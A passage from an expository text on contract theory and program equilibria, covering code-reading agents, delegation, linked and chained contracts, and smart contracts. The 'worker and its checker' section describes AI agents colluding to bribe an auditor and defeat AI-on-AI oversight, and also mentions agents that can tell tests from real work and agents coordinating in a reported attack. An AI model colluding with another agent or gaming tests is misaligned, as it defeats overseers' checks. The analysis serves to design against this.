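Their theorem applies to any two-player game with a finite number of actions. It shows that some set of voluntary commitments lets the players reach every outcome that is feasible (if necessary through a joint lottery over their actions) and individually rational, which are the first two of Forges's conditions.

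The players can hold the lottery without a referee. Each picks a random number between 0 and 1, and they add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If one player picks at random, the result is random whatever the other does. Each player also names a plan for the lottery to carry out and a fallback action. If the plans match, the commitments carry out the plan. If they don't, each player uses its fallback, which punishes the other for deviating.

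In the supplier exchange, either side can secure 1 by withholding. The theorem therefore allows any feasible division that gives both at least 1, including these:

| Illustration: agreed plan | Manufacturer's average gain | Firm's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Firm always works, manufacturer pays one time in three | 4.33 | 1 |
| Manufacturer always pays, firm works one time in three | 1 | 4.33 |
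| Both withhold | 1 | 1 |

Every row is an equilibrium. Conditional commitments can therefore make a deal enforceable, but the two sides still have to agree on which deal to enforce. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They think people who can talk first will usually settle on the same contract.

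Even if the two sides talk first, the deal may be uneven. Suppose the manufacturer publishes its program first, and the program cooperates only with partners that accept an average payoff of 1.01. The firm would get 1 by refusing, so it should accept. If both sides make such demands at once, the demands conflict and both get 1. A contractor should therefore be wary of a client that fixes its program early and then invites the contractor to read it.

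The other side must also be able to see the commitment. Kalai and colleagues cite a 1985 argument by Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro that hiring a representative cannot really change a game's outcome if the other side doesn't observe it. Later work found exceptions under a stricter definition of equilibrium. A firm that publishes a cooperative program without attestation is in much the same position as someone who gives a lawyer instructions that the opponent cannot see.

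### Language models as readers and writers

Until recently, people wrote nearly all the programs in this field. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could read and write them. The games had payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and lasted ten rounds.

In the reading test, each model read the code of 239 strategies from a public library and predicted whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and class names, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on programs that make random choices. Newer models would probably score higher.

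Cooperation would still be worthwhile if each program based its decision on a reader that is wrong 12% of the time. Two programs that mean to cooperate would then get 2.87 each on average, while one that always withholds would get 1.48. But nobody wrote the library's strategies to fool a reader, and a contractor with money at stake might write one that does.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each match lasted ten games of ten rounds. Before each new game, each copy could read its opponent's previous program and write a new one of its own. Some copies were told only to maximise their payoff, some were told to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others were allowed to deceive.

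The deceptive players did not do much better than their opponents, and they exploited the cooperative ones only moderately. The programs analysed the opponent's code much less after the first game and relied increasingly on simple rules based on earlier rounds, such as cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. These rules require repeated play, so the experiment shows little about firms that deal only once.

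The cooperative players' success also depended on the game. In simulations where the more successful of the three types became more common, both cooperative and deceptive populations were stable in the prisoner's dilemma. In a second game, where players moved around a grid collecting coins, players that simply maximised their payoff took over.

### Reading numbers instead of text

*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) replaces each program with a single parameter, an adjustable number like those that make up a neural network. A higher parameter makes its owner more likely to cooperate. It also makes the other side more likely to cooperate, and the coupling strength γ determines how much. If γ is 0, neither side responds to the other's parameter.

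Each side repeatedly adjusts its parameter in whatever direction raises its own payoff. Suppose both start with an even chance of cooperating. Cooperating a little more costs a side 2 if the other cooperates and 1 if it doesn't, or 1.5 on average. A little more cooperation from the other side is worth 3 or 4, or 3.5 on average. So raising the parameter pays if

3.5γ > 1.5, or γ > 3/7

In simulations with 100 values of γ and 20 starting points for each, cooperation took over close to this threshold.

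However, learning to cooperate does not guarantee an equilibrium. When γ was 0.7, well above the threshold, a side could gain about 1 by abandoning full cooperation, because the other side's response was too weak to punish it. When γ was 1.5, neither side could gain by switching.

Todorov and colleagues also let small neural networks learn how strongly to respond to each other. Networks that started with a strong response reached high payoffs, but those that started with no response did not reliably learn to cooperate. This weakens the hope that AI agents will discover conditional cooperation in training. The networks had only four hidden units, and the model assumes that one side's parameter affects the other's behaviour, whereas a client who reads the weights of a large model would first have to work out what they mean.

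### Partial transparency

In practice, an AI agent might know only which company made the other agent, or how it answered a few questions. Duclaux and colleagues studied such cases using eight programs and payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. A computer checked their proofs of the outcome for each pair. In two pairings, the outcome depends on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs, and they worked through both possibilities.

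With full transparency, the equilibria included full cooperation, partial cooperation and no cooperation. In simulations where programs with higher payoffs became more common, every population ended up cooperating fully.

With partial transparency, each program receives a probability for each of the eight programs it might be facing. It cooperates if the programs it would cooperate with have a combined probability above a threshold, which Duclaux and colleagues call its caution. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that these probabilities remove, and tested 101 levels of transparency with nine levels of caution.

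Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. When programs required a probability of 0.8 and received information about each other's behaviour, both sides withheld in every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required only 0.5 needed a transparency of 0.14, or 0.07 if the information was about the code's text. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. At a few low transparency levels, populations cycled without settling.

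These thresholds are specific to a set of eight small programs and would change with a different set. The paper's theorem about undetectable changes is more general. If each side can change what its program does without changing what the other side sees, and neither picks its program at random, then reading programs leaves the equilibria of the original game unchanged, so both firms in the supplier exchange withhold.

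Duclaux and colleagues compare this to Holmstrom's result that a signal is useful only if it adds information about the hidden action. In their example of black-box testing, the manufacturer sees only how the firm's AI agent answers a set of test questions, so the firm can change what the agent does on everything else. Testing deters this only if the agent cannot tell the tests from real work.

### A worker and its checker

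In the cases so far, the principal was one of the two parties reading each other's programs, so she benefited when they cooperated. If she hires one firm to do the work and another to check it, the two firms may collude against her.

Suppose the research firm uses the cheap model and offers an auditor part of the savings for a clean report. If both keep to this arrangement, each gets 3. The manufacturer rewards whoever exposes the bribe, so if only one of them reports it, that one gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both report it, each gets 1. These payoffs are the same as in the supplier exchange, but here the manufacturer wants the two sides to betray each other. If the firm's and auditor's AI agents can read each other's programs, the methods that made payment reliable in that exchange could also make the bribe reliable.

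Several proposals for keeping advanced AI systems safe use one AI to evaluate or argue against another, and collusion between the two would defeat the purpose. Duclaux and colleagues wrote their paper with this problem in mind, and they suggest that the designer control what the agents can learn about each other. Their thresholds show that a little information may be enough for collusion when the agents are not very cautious.

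The auditor has to read the worker's program to do its job, but the worker does not need to read the auditor's. Another of their theorems implies that blocking the worker's view of the auditor's program can be enough. If the research firm cannot detect a change in the auditor's program, then in any equilibrium where programs are not chosen at random, the auditor does whatever is best for itself given what the firm does, which here means reporting.

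The result assumes that both sides act at the same time. If the firm sees the auditor's report before it pays the bribe, its program could pay automatically after a clean report, and an auditor that had read the program could rely on this. The principal should therefore keep both the auditor's program and its report from the firm. She should also choose an auditor that uses a different underlying model from the firm's, since an agent that recognises its own model in the other agent already has a good deal of information about that agent.

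Duclaux and colleagues mention the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which some AI agents ended their own runs to get information for others. The attack is a reason to take collusion seriously, but it does not test the paper's theory, because those agents coordinated through a message board.

Competing contractors can collude too. Kalai and colleagues note that when sellers promise to match any competitor's price, each can do best by charging what a monopolist would. The promise removes the reason to undercut, even though it looks like a bargain for the buyer. If two research firms' AI agents can read each other's bidding code, they could keep the price of the supplier check high in the same way. Sealed bids would help, provided the agents can't read each other's bidding programs either.

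### What carries over to neural networks

Nobody can yet prove from a large model's weights that the model will work carefully. Duclaux and colleagues describe a major gap between their programs and large neural networks, and hope that research on models' internal computations will help close it.

The exact-copy program works with neural networks today because it can compare them without interpreting them. Two firms can run the same weights and surrounding code on attested hardware, and a few lines of ordinary code can check that the hashes match. But matching hashes are not evidence that the shared model does the job well.

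Proof-based conditions can apply to the ordinary code around the model. Rules such as "release the payment if the approved configuration starts" and "start the approved configuration if the other program will release the payment" are short enough to reason about. The research firm can use such a rule to commit to running the expensive model, but not to finding every sanctioned supplier, so the manufacturer may still need to base part of the payment on results.

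In a simple exchange like this one, the manufacturer could also deposit the payment before the work begins, so the firm's program would not have to predict what the manufacturer's program will do. Conditional programs are more useful when both sides have to act at once, or when neither can afford to tie up the money.

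## Contracts that depend on other contracts

When the manufacturer's and the research firm's programs read each other, each program could choose its owner's action directly. A principal who hires a contractor often has less control, because her program can commit her to what the contractor earns after a success but can't set how hard the contractor works. Anyone who reads that commitment therefore has to predict how the contractor will respond.

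### Hiring someone to compete

Suppose two manufacturers sell the same product. It costs nothing to make, and its price is 12 minus the total number of units they sell. If each maximises its own profit, each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16.

Now one manufacturer lets a contractor's AI agent choose its output and pays the contractor a tiny fraction of a score equal to the manufacturer's profit plus 3 for every unit sold. The rival reads this contract and expects the contractor to produce a lot. In equilibrium the contractor makes 6 units, the rival cuts back to 3, and the price falls to 3. The manufacturer earns 18 and the rival 9.

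Economists call this strategic delegation. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, an earlier version of Kalai and colleagues' paper, traces the idea to Thomas Schelling. A representative with irreversible instructions commits the person who hired him. But the advantage disappears if both sides delegate this way. If each manufacturer chooses its best bonus given the other's, each pays 2.4 per unit, makes 4.8 units and earns about 11.5.

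*Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) showed that delegation can also support cooperation, even when the representatives meet only once. Suppose each manufacturer pays its contractor a flat fee if the manufacturer's profit reaches 18, and nothing otherwise. If both contractors make 3 units, the price is 6, both reach the target and neither has a reason to make more. If one manufacturer switches to rewarding profit alone, there is an equilibrium in which the other's contractor makes 6 units and still reaches its target, while the manufacturer that switched earns 9 instead of 18.

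### Contracts that rivals cannot see

The bonus of 3 per unit works only if the rival sees it. If the rival assumed the bonus without seeing it and made 3 units, the manufacturer would secretly drop it, make 4.5 units and earn 20.25. The rival should expect this, so both return to 4 units.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that an unobservable contract cannot commit anyone if two conditions hold and everyone knows they hold. The first is that some contract solves the ordinary agency problems, and the second is that the principal and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort. The agent then plays as the principal would have played.

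These conditions usually fail. When they do, terms that the principal wrote only to motivate the agent or share risk can also commit the agent in its dealings with others. In the base example, a rival learns more from the contractor's balance sheet than from a contract that might be fake. If the rival knows that the contractor has no money to lose, it can work out, without seeing the contract, that the principal will pay nothing and accept low effort. If the contractor can post a deposit of 5, the rival should expect high effort instead.

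A public contract is also weaker evidence if the parties can change it in secret. Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, found that announcing such a contract can still commit the parties, depending on how the agents' actions affect one another and the other principal.

A rival who can read the AI agent's program still needs to see the contractor's contract, unless the contractor has also locked the program. Otherwise, a contractor whose pay rewards volume has a reason to replace a cautious program as soon as the rival has read it.

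### Linking two jobs with hidden effort

In *Observable Contracts as Commitments*, Katz (2006) let principals write contracts that depend on one another, which earlier work on delegation had mostly ruled out without a good reason. He proved a folk theorem, which shows that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. Unlike earlier folk theorems for delegation, his covers relationships with hidden action. It holds only if the contracts are observable and nobody can renegotiate them.

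An example shows what such contracts can add. Two manufacturers, A and B, buy from the same suppliers. Each hires its own research firm to check a different half of the suppliers, and both can use all the results. A successful check is worth 20 to the manufacturer that paid for it and 10 to the other. The research firms have the same costs and success rates as in the base example and no money to lose, so a manufacturer must pay its firm 10 after a success to get high effort.

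If both manufacturers pay for high effort, each keeps 0.8 × 20 − 8 = 8 from its own check and gains 0.8 × 10 = 8 from the other's.

| Illustration: A's gain / B's gain | B pays for high effort | B accepts low effort |
|---|---|---|
| A pays for high effort | 16 / 16 | 13 / 18 |
| A accepts low effort | 18 / 13 | 15 / 15 |

With separate contracts, each manufacturer accepts low effort, because paying for high effort costs it 2 whatever the other does. They can do better if each contract includes the clause "pay 10 after a success if the other manufacturer's contract has this clause too, and otherwise pay nothing". If B leaves the clause out, A's research firm has no reason to work hard and B gets at most 15. Both therefore include it and get 16.

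Uneven divisions are also possible, as with programs that read each other, as long as each manufacturer gets at least the 15 it can secure by paying nothing.

The hidden-action problem inside each job remains, and each research firm still earns a rent of 5, because a clause about B's contract gives A no evidence of what its own research firm did. The rent can also prevent cooperation. If a check is worth only 5 to the other manufacturer instead of 10, each manufacturer keeps 12 when both pay for high effort and 12.5 when neither does. No link between the contracts would then lead both to pay, although high effort would add 0.3 × 25 − 3 = 4.5 to the total surplus of each job. Linked contracts help here only if the benefit to the other manufacturer is above about 6.7. Verifying effort would help whatever the size of that benefit, since a manufacturer could pay 3 instead of 8.

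Each manufacturer also has to see the other's whole agreement. A could publish the clause while its research firm secretly promises to hand back any bonus. The firm would then shirk, and A would get 18 at B's expense. Attestation can show that a payment program contains the clause, but it can't rule out a second agreement.

### Referring to another contract's text

A clause such as "if the other contract has this clause too" is hard to define. Peters and Szentes (2009), in an early version of *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, discuss two firms that each promise to charge a high price if the other does, and a price equal to cost otherwise. These promises allow both firms to charge the high price, but they also allow both to charge cost. Other promises contradict each other, as when two shops each promise to undercut the other.

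Some American states exempt another state's residents from income tax if that state has a "reciprocal" law. An unconditional exemption should not count as reciprocal, because the first state could then tax the other's residents while its own residents stayed exempt. But defining a reciprocal law as one that exempts residents of states with reciprocal laws is circular.

Peters and Szentes solve this by numbering every possible text, a technique that the logician Kurt Gödel invented. The contract can then identify itself without containing a copy of itself:

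1. Write a template with a blank, x: "Cooperate if the other contract is the text you get by taking text number x and writing x in its blank. Otherwise withhold."
2. Look up the template's own number. Suppose it is 1,234, though real numbers would be far longer.
3. Write 1,234 in the blank. The result is a complete contract.
4. To apply it, take text number 1,234, which is the template, and write 1,234 in its blank. This produces the contract from step 3, so the contract requires the other side to have submitted the same text.

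A similar construction lets two different contracts refer to each other. The manufacturer and the research firm would need this because they have different jobs. Software can often read its own file instead of using the numbering, but the numbering shows that an ordinary written contract could also refer to itself without an outside mediator to interpret it.

Peters and Szentes (2012) obtain a folk theorem when nobody has private information. With private information, the contracts they study support fewer outcomes than a central designer could. *Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems* (Szentes 2015) describes the trade-off behind this result. A contract that depends on its author's private information can fit the action to that information, but may reveal it to everyone who reads the contract.

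For instance, suppose a manufacturer's partner firm knows which of two equally likely markets will grow. Under the agreed plan, both firms enter that market, and the manufacturer earns 3. If the manufacturer refuses the plan, the partner competes with it, and the manufacturer earns 4 in the growing market and nothing in the other. A central designer could privately ask the partner which market will grow and tell the manufacturer only if it had joined the plan. If the manufacturer refused, it would have to guess and would earn 2 on average, so it joins.

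With contracts alone, the manufacturer's contract can act on the market only if the partner's contract reveals it. The manufacturer can then submit a different contract that uses the same information to enter the growing market and earn 4, so the plan fails. DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs avoid this problem if the partner can prove what it knows, because they disclose that information only to a program that has committed to the plan.

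Revealing information in a contract can also help. In *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, Celik and Peters (2014) assume that contracts are void unless they all agree, so nobody can commit to punishing a refusal. In their example, two firms with private costs discuss a cartel. The price is 80 minus total output. Suppose everyone knows that the first firm's unit cost is 48, and the second firm's is equally likely to be 52 or 80.

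If the second firm's offer reveals nothing about its cost, the first firm expects a profit of about 204 from refusing. If the offer reveals the cost, the first firm's profit from refusing is either 144 or 256, which averages 200. Revealing the cost therefore makes refusing slightly less attractive, so the second firm can get the first to accept slightly worse terms. Celik and Peters show that such contracts can support outcomes that a central designer who is equally unable to punish could not.

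### Several principals and one contractor

Szentes extends the analysis to principals who compete for the same agent. In his opening example, the principals are two sellers and the agent is a buyer who values one seller's product at 9 and the other's at 8.5. The sellers don't know which product the buyer prefers, have no costs, and charge whole-number prices. If they set prices independently, the price is at most 2. If their contracts refer to each other, the buyer pays 9, because each seller can charge 9 to a buyer who prefers its product and promise to charge nothing if the other seller's contract is any different.

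The buyer still gets the preferred product, so this only moves money from the buyer to the sellers. When a contractor's costs are hidden, the same method can reduce the total surplus. Suppose two manufacturers want the same research firm's only free week. The job is worth 9 to each and costs the firm 2 or 6, with equal probability. If they compete, they bid the fee up to 9, the firm always accepts and the average surplus is 5. If each contract offers 2 as long as the other does the same, and 9 otherwise, neither manufacturer gains by raising its offer. The firm then refuses the job when its cost is 6, so the average surplus falls to 3.5.

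Szentes proves this more generally for identical principals when the agent can deal with only one of them and the agent's private information doesn't affect what a given deal is worth to a principal. Competition leads to an efficient outcome when contracts aren't linked. Linking them makes the outcome a single monopolist would choose an equilibrium too, although the principals may still compete.

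Price-matching promises are a familiar, simpler version of these contracts. Szentes cites a 1991 study of two North Carolina supermarket chains, Winn-Dixie and Food Lion. After Winn-Dixie promised to match competitors' prices, the two chains' prices became coordinated and shoppers were worse off. Most studies of promises to beat a competitor's price found no such effect. Szentes argues for prohibiting contracts on contracts in markets like these because they make collusion easier, even if they don't always lead to it.

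Szentes also gives a case in which linked contracts increase welfare. Two sellers with no costs serve different customers, so each is a monopolist. If half the customers value the product at 10 and half at 4, each seller charges 10 and sells to only half its customers. With linked contracts, each seller could promise its customers a large payment unless the other seller charges a competitive price. Both would then sell at a price of zero and serve everyone. Szentes doubts that anyone would write such a contract, since it would be like a bank tying a financial analyst's wage to what a sports club pays its manager.

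A broad ban could do more practical harm by preventing a principal from checking what else her contractor has signed. Suppose the research firm accepts the contract that pays it 5 after a success and costs it 5 after a failure. It then buys insurance that pays 10 after a failure. The premium is 2, which is fair if the insurer expects careful work. The firm now receives 3 whatever happens, so it can skip the careful work without losing any money. The insurer loses 3 on average, and the principal gets low effort.

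*Moral hazard and nonexclusive contracts* (Bisin and Guaitoli, 2004) studies financial markets in which nobody can monitor an agent's other contracts. Depending on the conditions, the agent either doesn't take the best action, or takes it but signs several contracts, and the firms that sell them make profits even though competitors can enter freely. A clause that cancels the research firm's pay if it holds such insurance would make one contract depend on another, but it wouldn't help manufacturers fix prices. A sensible ban would therefore cover links to a competitor's offer and leave a principal free to ask about her own contractor's commitments.

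### Chains of subcontractors

The research firm may pass part of the job to a subcontractor that reads Turkish filings. The manufacturer benefits from that work but has no contract with the subcontractor. Watson (2024), in *Contractual Chains*, asks whether separate two-party contracts can still lead to the best outcome. His model doesn't allow contracts on contracts, so a contract can depend on what a third party does but not on what that party has signed. Nobody sees the negotiations between other pairs.

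His answer is yes if a chain of possible contracts connects everyone and every productive action is verifiable by all. Suppose reading the filings costs the subcontractor 3 and is worth 8 to the manufacturer. Watson's method would work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer and the research firm sign first. The manufacturer will pay 5 if the subcontractor reads the filings, and the firm will owe a large penalty if it doesn't.
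2. The research firm and the subcontractor sign next. The firm will pay 4 for the reading, and the subcontractor will owe the firm a large penalty if it doesn't do it.
3. If the subcontractor refuses to sign, the research firm can cancel its contract with the manufacturer free of charge, provided that it does so at once. Cancelling later costs money.
4. The subcontractor reads the filings. The manufacturer gains 3, and the other two gain 1 each.

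Watson calls the first contract an assurance contract because the research firm guarantees what someone further down the chain will do. The order of signing also prevents the manufacturer from getting the work for free. If the manufacturer refused to sign, the research firm would know before hiring the subcontractor and would not spend 4 on work that benefits only the manufacturer.

In longer chains, the parties need time to react to one another. One of Watson's examples has two technology firms, each with its own supplier. If every pair has to offer and accept terms within two rounds, each supplier could walk away at the end and get 9, and each technology firm could get at least 2. No agreement can give all four this much, because that would take at least 22 and the best plan produces only 16. A successful procedure lets each pair commit early and still cancel later if other contracts fall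 through. Some chains of ten firms need at least nine rounds, and Watson's procedure has 18. AI agents could finish these quickly, though people might find them tedious.

The method has weaknesses. The penalties in Watson's proof are many times the largest amount at stake, although smaller ones may be enough in a given case. A research firm with no assets cannot credibly guarantee anyone's work. Worse outcomes can also be equilibria, so the parties have to settle on the good one.

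### What an opaque tier costs

Watson's result depends on everyone being able to verify the work. Suppose instead that the subcontractor does the whole job in the base example, its effort is hidden, and neither it nor the research firm has money to lose. The subcontractor has to receive 10 after a success to work hard. If the manufacturer pays the research firm s after a success, the firm will offer the subcontractor this bonus only if

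0.8(s − 10) ≥ 0.5s

The left side is the firm's gain if it passes on the bonus, and the right side is its gain if it pays the subcontractor nothing and accepts low effort. The manufacturer would have to pay at least 26.67, more than the 20 that a success is worth.

| Illustration: what the manufacturer can verify | Expected pay for high effort | Research firm's gain | Subcontractor's rent | Manufacturer's gain |
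|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the result | 21.33 | 13.33 | 5 | −5.33 |
| The result and the subcontract | 8.00 | 0 | 5 | 8.00 |
| The subcontractor's effort | 3.00 | 0 | 0 | 13.00 |

In the middle row, the manufacturer pays 10 after a success only if the subcontract passes on all 10. This removes the research firm's gain but not the subcontractor's rent. The manufacturer still does better by accepting low effort and keeping 10, just as it would if it hired the subcontractor directly. If a success were worth 40, however, the manufacturer would buy high effort when the subcontract is visible. With a hidden subcontract, a success would have to be worth more than about 71.

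*Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts* (Mookherjee and Reichelstein, 1995) found that a principal can entirely avoid the extra incentive problems of subcontracting if she can monitor each party's contribution well enough and the parties sign in a particular order. These conditions are generally necessary too. *Delegated Contracting* (2025) considers a principal who cannot see her delegate negotiate but can restrict which sets of contracts the delegate may offer. In the illustration, the principal could forbid any subcontract that pays less than 10 after a success, but she would need a way to enforce the rule.

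Checking only the finished job causes a different problem when two subcontractors contribute to it. In the *Supplement to "Contractual Chains"* (2024), Watson considers a manager with two workers. Each worker's effort costs 3 and is worth 5 to the manager. A court can verify whether both worked, but not whether just one did.

A bonus of 4 for each worker if both work would seem to be enough. The manager would keep 10 − 8 = 2, and each worker would gain 1. But the manager can sign with one worker and secretly refuse to sign with the other. The first worker expects the bonus and works. The second doesn't, so the manager owes nothing and keeps 5. (The supplement gives 3, but the payoffs it states imply 5, and either is more than 2.)

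Changing the bonus does not help. To get both workers to work, the manager must promise each a bonus of at least 3. If she leaves one worker out, she saves the other's bonus and loses at most 2, the surplus from the missing worker. Watson proves that no procedure for private contracting solves the problem and that in every equilibrium neither worker works.

Contracts that depend on other contracts can solve this problem. Suppose the first worker's contract also pays 4 if the manager has not signed a matching contract with the second. Leaving out the second worker would then give the manager 5 − 4 = 1, so she prefers to sign with both and keep 2. Separate evidence of each worker's effort would also solve the problem, without requiring anyone to read the other contract.

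For the supplier check, the manufacturer should therefore ask for evidence at every tier where someone could save money by doing less. If the subcontractor runs an AI agent, it must supply its own attestation, which the payment program must check. If effort at that tier stays hidden, the manufacturer should at least make its payment depend on the subcontract's bonus.

The research firm may object that showing the subcontract would reveal its costs and suppliers. A program in protected hardware could instead read the contract and report only that it pays at least 10 after a success. The subcontractor could still secretly promise to hand the bonus back. The manufacturer can reduce that risk by paying the subcontractor's bonus directly, though the money could still return to the research firm by another route.

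Errors also add up along a chain. If each of five tiers has a 2% chance of failing its check despite honest work, independently of the others, about 10% of honest jobs will have at least one false alarm. A contract that stops all payment after any alarm would withhold pay from four honest firms because of an error at the fifth. A better contract would hold back only the pay of the tier that failed its check.

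## Fixing terms in a smart contract

Linked contracts help only if each party does what it signed, and a party may later be better off breaking its contract. A smart contract, a program that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules, is meant to remove that choice. It usually runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that no single one can secretly alter an entry.

Nick Szabo, who proposed smart contracts in 1994, compared them to a vending machine. Gans (2019), in *The Fine Print in Smart Contracts*, describes a simple version for a sale between strangers in different countries:

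1. The buyer deposits the price in the program.
2. The contract names an event, such as a shipping company's record of delivery, and a deadline.
3. If that record appears in time, the program pays the seller.
4. If it doesn't, the program refunds the buyer.

After the deposit, the buyer cannot withhold payment from a seller who has delivered, and the seller cannot take the money without shipping anything. An ordinary escrow agent offers the same protection, and Gans does not try to determine which is cheaper. Both arrangements control the payment, but neither can make anyone do the work.

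### An investment only one client can use

Suppose the research firm could build a tool that reads the manufacturer's supplier records. Building it costs 6, and it is worth 10 to the manufacturer and nothing to anyone else. If the two sides leave the price open until the tool exists, the firm will already have spent the 6 when they bargain and cannot recover it by walking away. They split the 10 evenly, so the firm receives 5 and loses 1 overall, and a firm that expects this will not build the tool.

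The two can avoid this hold-up by locking a price of 7 before the firm starts. Any price between 6 and 10 would work.

| Illustration | Firm's gain | Manufacturer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price left open, firm builds anyway | −1 | 5 | 4 |
| Price left open, firm does not build | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Price locked at 7, delivery verified | 1 | 3 | 4 |

A written contract would also work if courts reliably enforced the original price. *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* (Holden and Malani, 2019) uses an American case to show why they may not. The Alaska Packers' Association hired fishermen in San Francisco for $50 for the season plus two cents per salmon. Once the company had shipped them to Alaska, they refused to fish for less than $100 plus the two cents. The trial court upheld the higher pay, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 1902. Later research found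 evidence that the fishermen were exploiting the company's position, but also evidence that they had a genuine complaint about the nets.

Holden and Malani propose keeping such disputes out of court by having a program take a penalty from whichever side departs from the agreed procedure. Courts often refuse to enforce penalties larger than the actual loss, even though such penalties deter breaches best. They claim that smart contracts can impose damages that the parties cannot renegotiate and courts cannot block or reverse.

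The claim about courts seems too strong. A judge may be unable to stop the program but can order the firm that received the money to return it. Holden and Malani expect judges to leave such penalties alone if experienced parties agreed to them in advance, except where one side had far more bargaining power. Both consulted for a blockchain start-up at the time, though they state that this had no bearing on the question.

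### Evidence the program can use

The locked price restores the investment only if the program can detect whether the firm has delivered. A blockchain can show that someone entered a record at a certain time and that nobody has changed it since, but it cannot show that the record is true. Someone has to supply the outside facts, and they can make a mistake or take a bribe.

Gans separates two costs of evidence. One party performs an obligation at a cost of c. The other can check for itself at a cost of m. If it finds a breach, it can demand evidence that would satisfy a third party, which costs an honest performer z to produce. A party that cannot produce it pays damages of d. Being honest therefore saves d − z whenever the other side checks, so the other side has to check with a probability of at least

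c / (d − z)

If c is 3, z is 1, d is 7 and m is 1, the other side must check half the time, at an average cost of 0.5. A shared ledger that lowers m to 0.1 cuts this cost to 0.05. But if z reaches 7, no amount of checking helps. Gans expects blockchains to lower m but finds nothing in them that lowers z by itself. Digital records may even raise z, because they are easier to forge than paper.

The evidence must also be available to a party that gains from submitting it. If only the manufacturer receives a delivery receipt, and submitting it triggers the payment of 7, the manufacturer has an incentive to withhold it. The firm should therefore hold the proof of delivery. Otherwise, the program could pay by default unless the manufacturer submits proof that nothing arrived, though such proof may be hard to find.

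Sensors can supply evidence about some physical goods. Gans also suggests that a machine-learning model could use such data to estimate how likely it is that a party has performed, and that the program could pay if the estimate were high enough. A model that judges an AI agent's work needs the same testing as any other inspector, including on work designed to fool it.

### When only the two parties know the quality

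Sometimes both sides know whether the work is good but neither can prove it. Gans adapts a procedure from the economists John Moore and Rafael Repullo that gives both a reason to tell the truth. Suppose the firm can deliver a good tool worth 10 to the manufacturer or a poor one worth 2. The price is 7, and both sides deposit enough to cover every payment below.

1. The manufacturer reports whether the tool is good or poor. If it reports "good", the program pays the firm 7.
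2. If it reports "poor", the firm can accept the complaint. The manufacturer then returns the tool, pays nothing and receives 1 in compensation.
3. The firm can challenge the complaint instead. The manufacturer immediately pays the firm a fine of 3, and must either keep the tool for 5 or return it and receive 1.
4. If the manufacturer returns the tool after a challenge, the firm pays a fine of 6 to a third party.

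A manufacturer that falsely calls a good tool poor can expect a challenge. It will then keep the tool, because 10 − 5 is more than 1, and pay 8 in total instead of 7. If the tool is poor, the manufacturer will return it, because 2 − 5 is less than 1. A firm that challenges an honest complaint therefore pays a net 4, instead of the 1 it would have paid by accepting the complaint. So the manufacturer reports honestly, and the firm does better by delivering a good tool.

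The program makes the fines certain, but the procedure depends on the manufacturer being unable to use the tool after returning it. A manufacturer that can keep a copy will choose "return" every time and get 11 instead of 5. To prevent this, the firm would have to run the tool in protected hardware that can delete it.

Both sides must also know the quality, and each must know that the other knows it. Holden and Malani accept that their proposal does not solve this "common knowledge problem". The procedure suits the supplier check poorly, because the firms may not know on delivery whether the 400 answers are right.

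### Changed circumstances and faulty code

A locked price can also prevent a sensible change. Suppose the firm has spent the 6 when the government changes the format of its sanctions list, and finishing the tool will cost another 8. Finishing is still worthwhile, because the completed tool is worth 10. But the firm would receive only 7, so it stops, and a surplus of 2 is lost.

The firm may also finish a tool that isn't worth finishing. If the change leaves the tool worth only 4 and finishing it costs 5, the firm will still finish it to collect the 7, which wastes 1.

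In *Smart contracts vs incomplete contracts*, Vatiero argues that smart contracts can be more expensive than ordinary ones when something unexpected happens. Under an ordinary contract, a court can fill gaps and interpret terms. For example, a New Hampshire court upheld a higher price for a contractor who unexpectedly hit rock while digging a cellar. A program that keeps courts out prevents hold-up, but it also prevents helpful adjustments like this one.

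How much this matters depends on how likely a change is. If the extra cost of 8 arises with probability q and nobody adjusts the price, the firm expects to receive 7(1 − q). It will invest 6 only if q is at most one in seven. A principal can reduce the risk by giving an arbitrator the power to change the price, but then either side can try to persuade the arbitrator to make an unjustified change.

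A smart contract also executes any mistakes in its code. In 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in the DAO, an investment fund built from smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, and diverted $50–60 million. Much of the Ethereum community then agreed to change the ledger to reverse the theft. Others refused and kept the original ledger, now called Ethereum Classic.

Investors recovered their money because enough people were willing to override a contract that was supposed to be unchangeable. Vatiero also sees a danger in this, because a majority could change a ledger for its own benefit. Two firms with 7 at stake should not expect a majority to change the ledger, whether to rescue them or to benefit itself, and should focus on testing the code.

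### When both sides want a change

Preventing breach is enough to solve the hold-up example. If the manufacturer demands a lower price after the firm has built the tool, the firm can refuse, deliver and collect its 7. A program is much less able to fix the terms when both sides want to change them, because they can sign a new agreement outside it. After the change in the sanctions list, the manufacturer could promise the firm an extra 2 on delivery. The firm would then finish the tool, and each side would be 1 better off than if the firm had stopped.

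When the principal cannot see effort, however, the possibility of a later agreement can do harm. The risk-averse contractor from the renegotiation example above illustrates Fudenberg and Tirole's result. It would accept a guaranteed 16 for careful work or a guaranteed 9 for careless work, and its original, risky contract makes it just willing to work carefully.

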